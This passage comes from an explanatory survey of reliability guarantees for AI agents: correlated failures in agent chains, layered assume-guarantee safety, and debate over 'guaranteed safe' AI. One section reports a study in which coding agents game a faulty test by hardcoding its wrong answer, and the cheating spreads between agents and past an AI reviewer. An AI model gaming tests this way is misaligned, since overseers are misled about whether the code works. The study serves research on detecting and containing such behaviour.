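These results hold for any text the model produces, so they remain valid after retraining or a change of model. For the same reason, they don't guarantee the quality of the text. A type can require a reviewing agent to return either "approve" or "reject", but the agent may still approve bad code.

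### Can reliabilities be multiplied?

Some contracts include a success probability so that they cover quality as well. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, Bhardwaj (2026) gives each agent preconditions, invariants, limits on its authority and recovery steps. Software checks these conditions while the agent runs, and engineers estimate from test runs how often the agent satisfies them. If each agent's output meets the next agent's preconditions, and a few other compatibility conditions hold, the reliability of a chain of agents is at least the product of the reliabilities of the agents and handovers. This bound also assumes that, after a good handover, the second agent's success is independent of the first's.

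The rule for learned policies in sequence didn't need independence, because its bound for the second policy held from every state in the entry set. Here, the success rates are averages over many tasks, so if the first agent succeeds mainly on easy tasks, the second will do better on those tasks than its average.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how strongly two agents' failures are correlated. Two copies of one model handled 6,000 retail and financial tasks in sequence, and ordinary code scored the results. The first copy failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent.

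When both agents in a chain must succeed, multiplying their success rates gives a safe but pessimistic estimate, 38% when the true rate was 60%. The error is dangerous if the second agent is a backup or a reviewer, because multiplying the failure rates predicts that both will fail on about 15% of tasks, less than half the true figure. In other tests, agents that never saw each other's output also tended to fail together.

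Using a different model helps only a little. When at least one agent failed, both failed 90% of the time if they were copies of the same model and 79% of the time if their models came from different companies. Presumably some tasks were hard for all of these models.

Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore offer a bound that doesn't assume independence. They measure how often each agent, each pair and each group of three succeeds on the same tasks. A linear program then finds the lowest probability that all the agents succeed that fits these measurements, allowing for sampling error. For four agents and 717 tasks, the measurements for single agents and pairs gave a bound of 24.6%, and adding those for groups of three raised it to 41.2%. All four agents succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks.

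However, these measurements require the agents to run on the same tasks. If engineers replace one agent, they have to repeat every measurement that involves it, which removes much of the benefit of verifying the agents separately.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides the safety of a single agent into three layers. For a care robot, the first layer checks its plan against instructions and policy, the second checks that the robot is permitted to act under the conditions in the building, and the third controls its movements. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. The probability that all three guarantees hold is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given both. This formula is exact and doesn't assume that the guarantees are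 independent.

These probabilities are hard to estimate. Steps in a run depend on earlier ones, so standard statistical bounds don't apply directly, and changing the model requires new estimates. Bensalem and colleagues leave groups of agents to future work, because their first layer checks instructions from a person and certifies nothing about messages from other agents.

### Does good behaviour alone carry over to a group?

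In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested 20,111 agents on programming problems. In the main experiments, each problem included a test with a wrong expected answer, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid instructed agents not to work around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Among GPT-5.6 Luna agents working alone, 7% cheated, for example by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer.

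Agents working in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem none of the agents cheated, so the effect depended on the task.

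The agents' environment changed during these experiments, but the model's weights did not. A low cheating rate measured on agents working alone is a guarantee under the assumption that the agent sees no cheating. In a group, each agent sees what the others write, so the assumption holds only while the others all keep the same guarantee.

Induction over time would justify this circular argument if no agent were ever the first to break its guarantee. But if each of 256 agents independently cheats 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that at least one does. Every agent that sees the cheat is then operating under a false assumption that the others keep their guarantees, so the 1% rate measured in isolation no longer applies to it, and these agents' failures are no longer independent.

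Even the assumption that everyone else follows the rules is too weak to ensure that an agent will follow them too. When agents saw a record of six teammates who had kept their guarantee and honestly failed the faulty test, 14% cheated. None cheated when the record was empty.

Engineers could try to enforce the assumption by filtering what agents see. Rejecting cheats is not enough to stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

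Alternatively, an agent could keep its guarantee under a weaker assumption. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Even if these cases were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. The cases also cover only one kind of task. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

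### "Guaranteed safe" AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a more ambitious use of verification. An AI system would come with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its environment, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. In contract terms, the world model is the assumption and the specification is the guarantee.

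The taxiing airplane had all three on a small scale. Its world model described how steering commands move the plane, and its specification was to stay close to the centre line. For an agent that sends emails, the world model would also have to cover how people might respond. The proposal doesn't require a complete model of the world, but the model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, over-approximating cautiously where possible.

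In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather that effort go directly into working out what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that engineers have known the practical limits of such proofs for decades, and that people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

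One of the proposal's co-authors answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Another supporter of provable safety replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers should design systems whose safety can be verified, and that AI's growing mathematical ability may soon make this practical. Finding proofs has become much easier with AI's mathematical progress in 2026, which supports the second point. But a proof about a world model can't show that the model is accurate, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection still stands. In 2026, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* still presented verifiable learned world models as a vision.

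The British research agency ARIA funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which originally planned to develop a general-purpose workflow along similar lines. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme, explaining in November 2025 that frontier models had exceeded expectations (ARIA, 2025). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis*, the programme now builds mathematical tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified artifacts. Possible applications include secure software and hardware, where the proof covers the product and not the model that made it.
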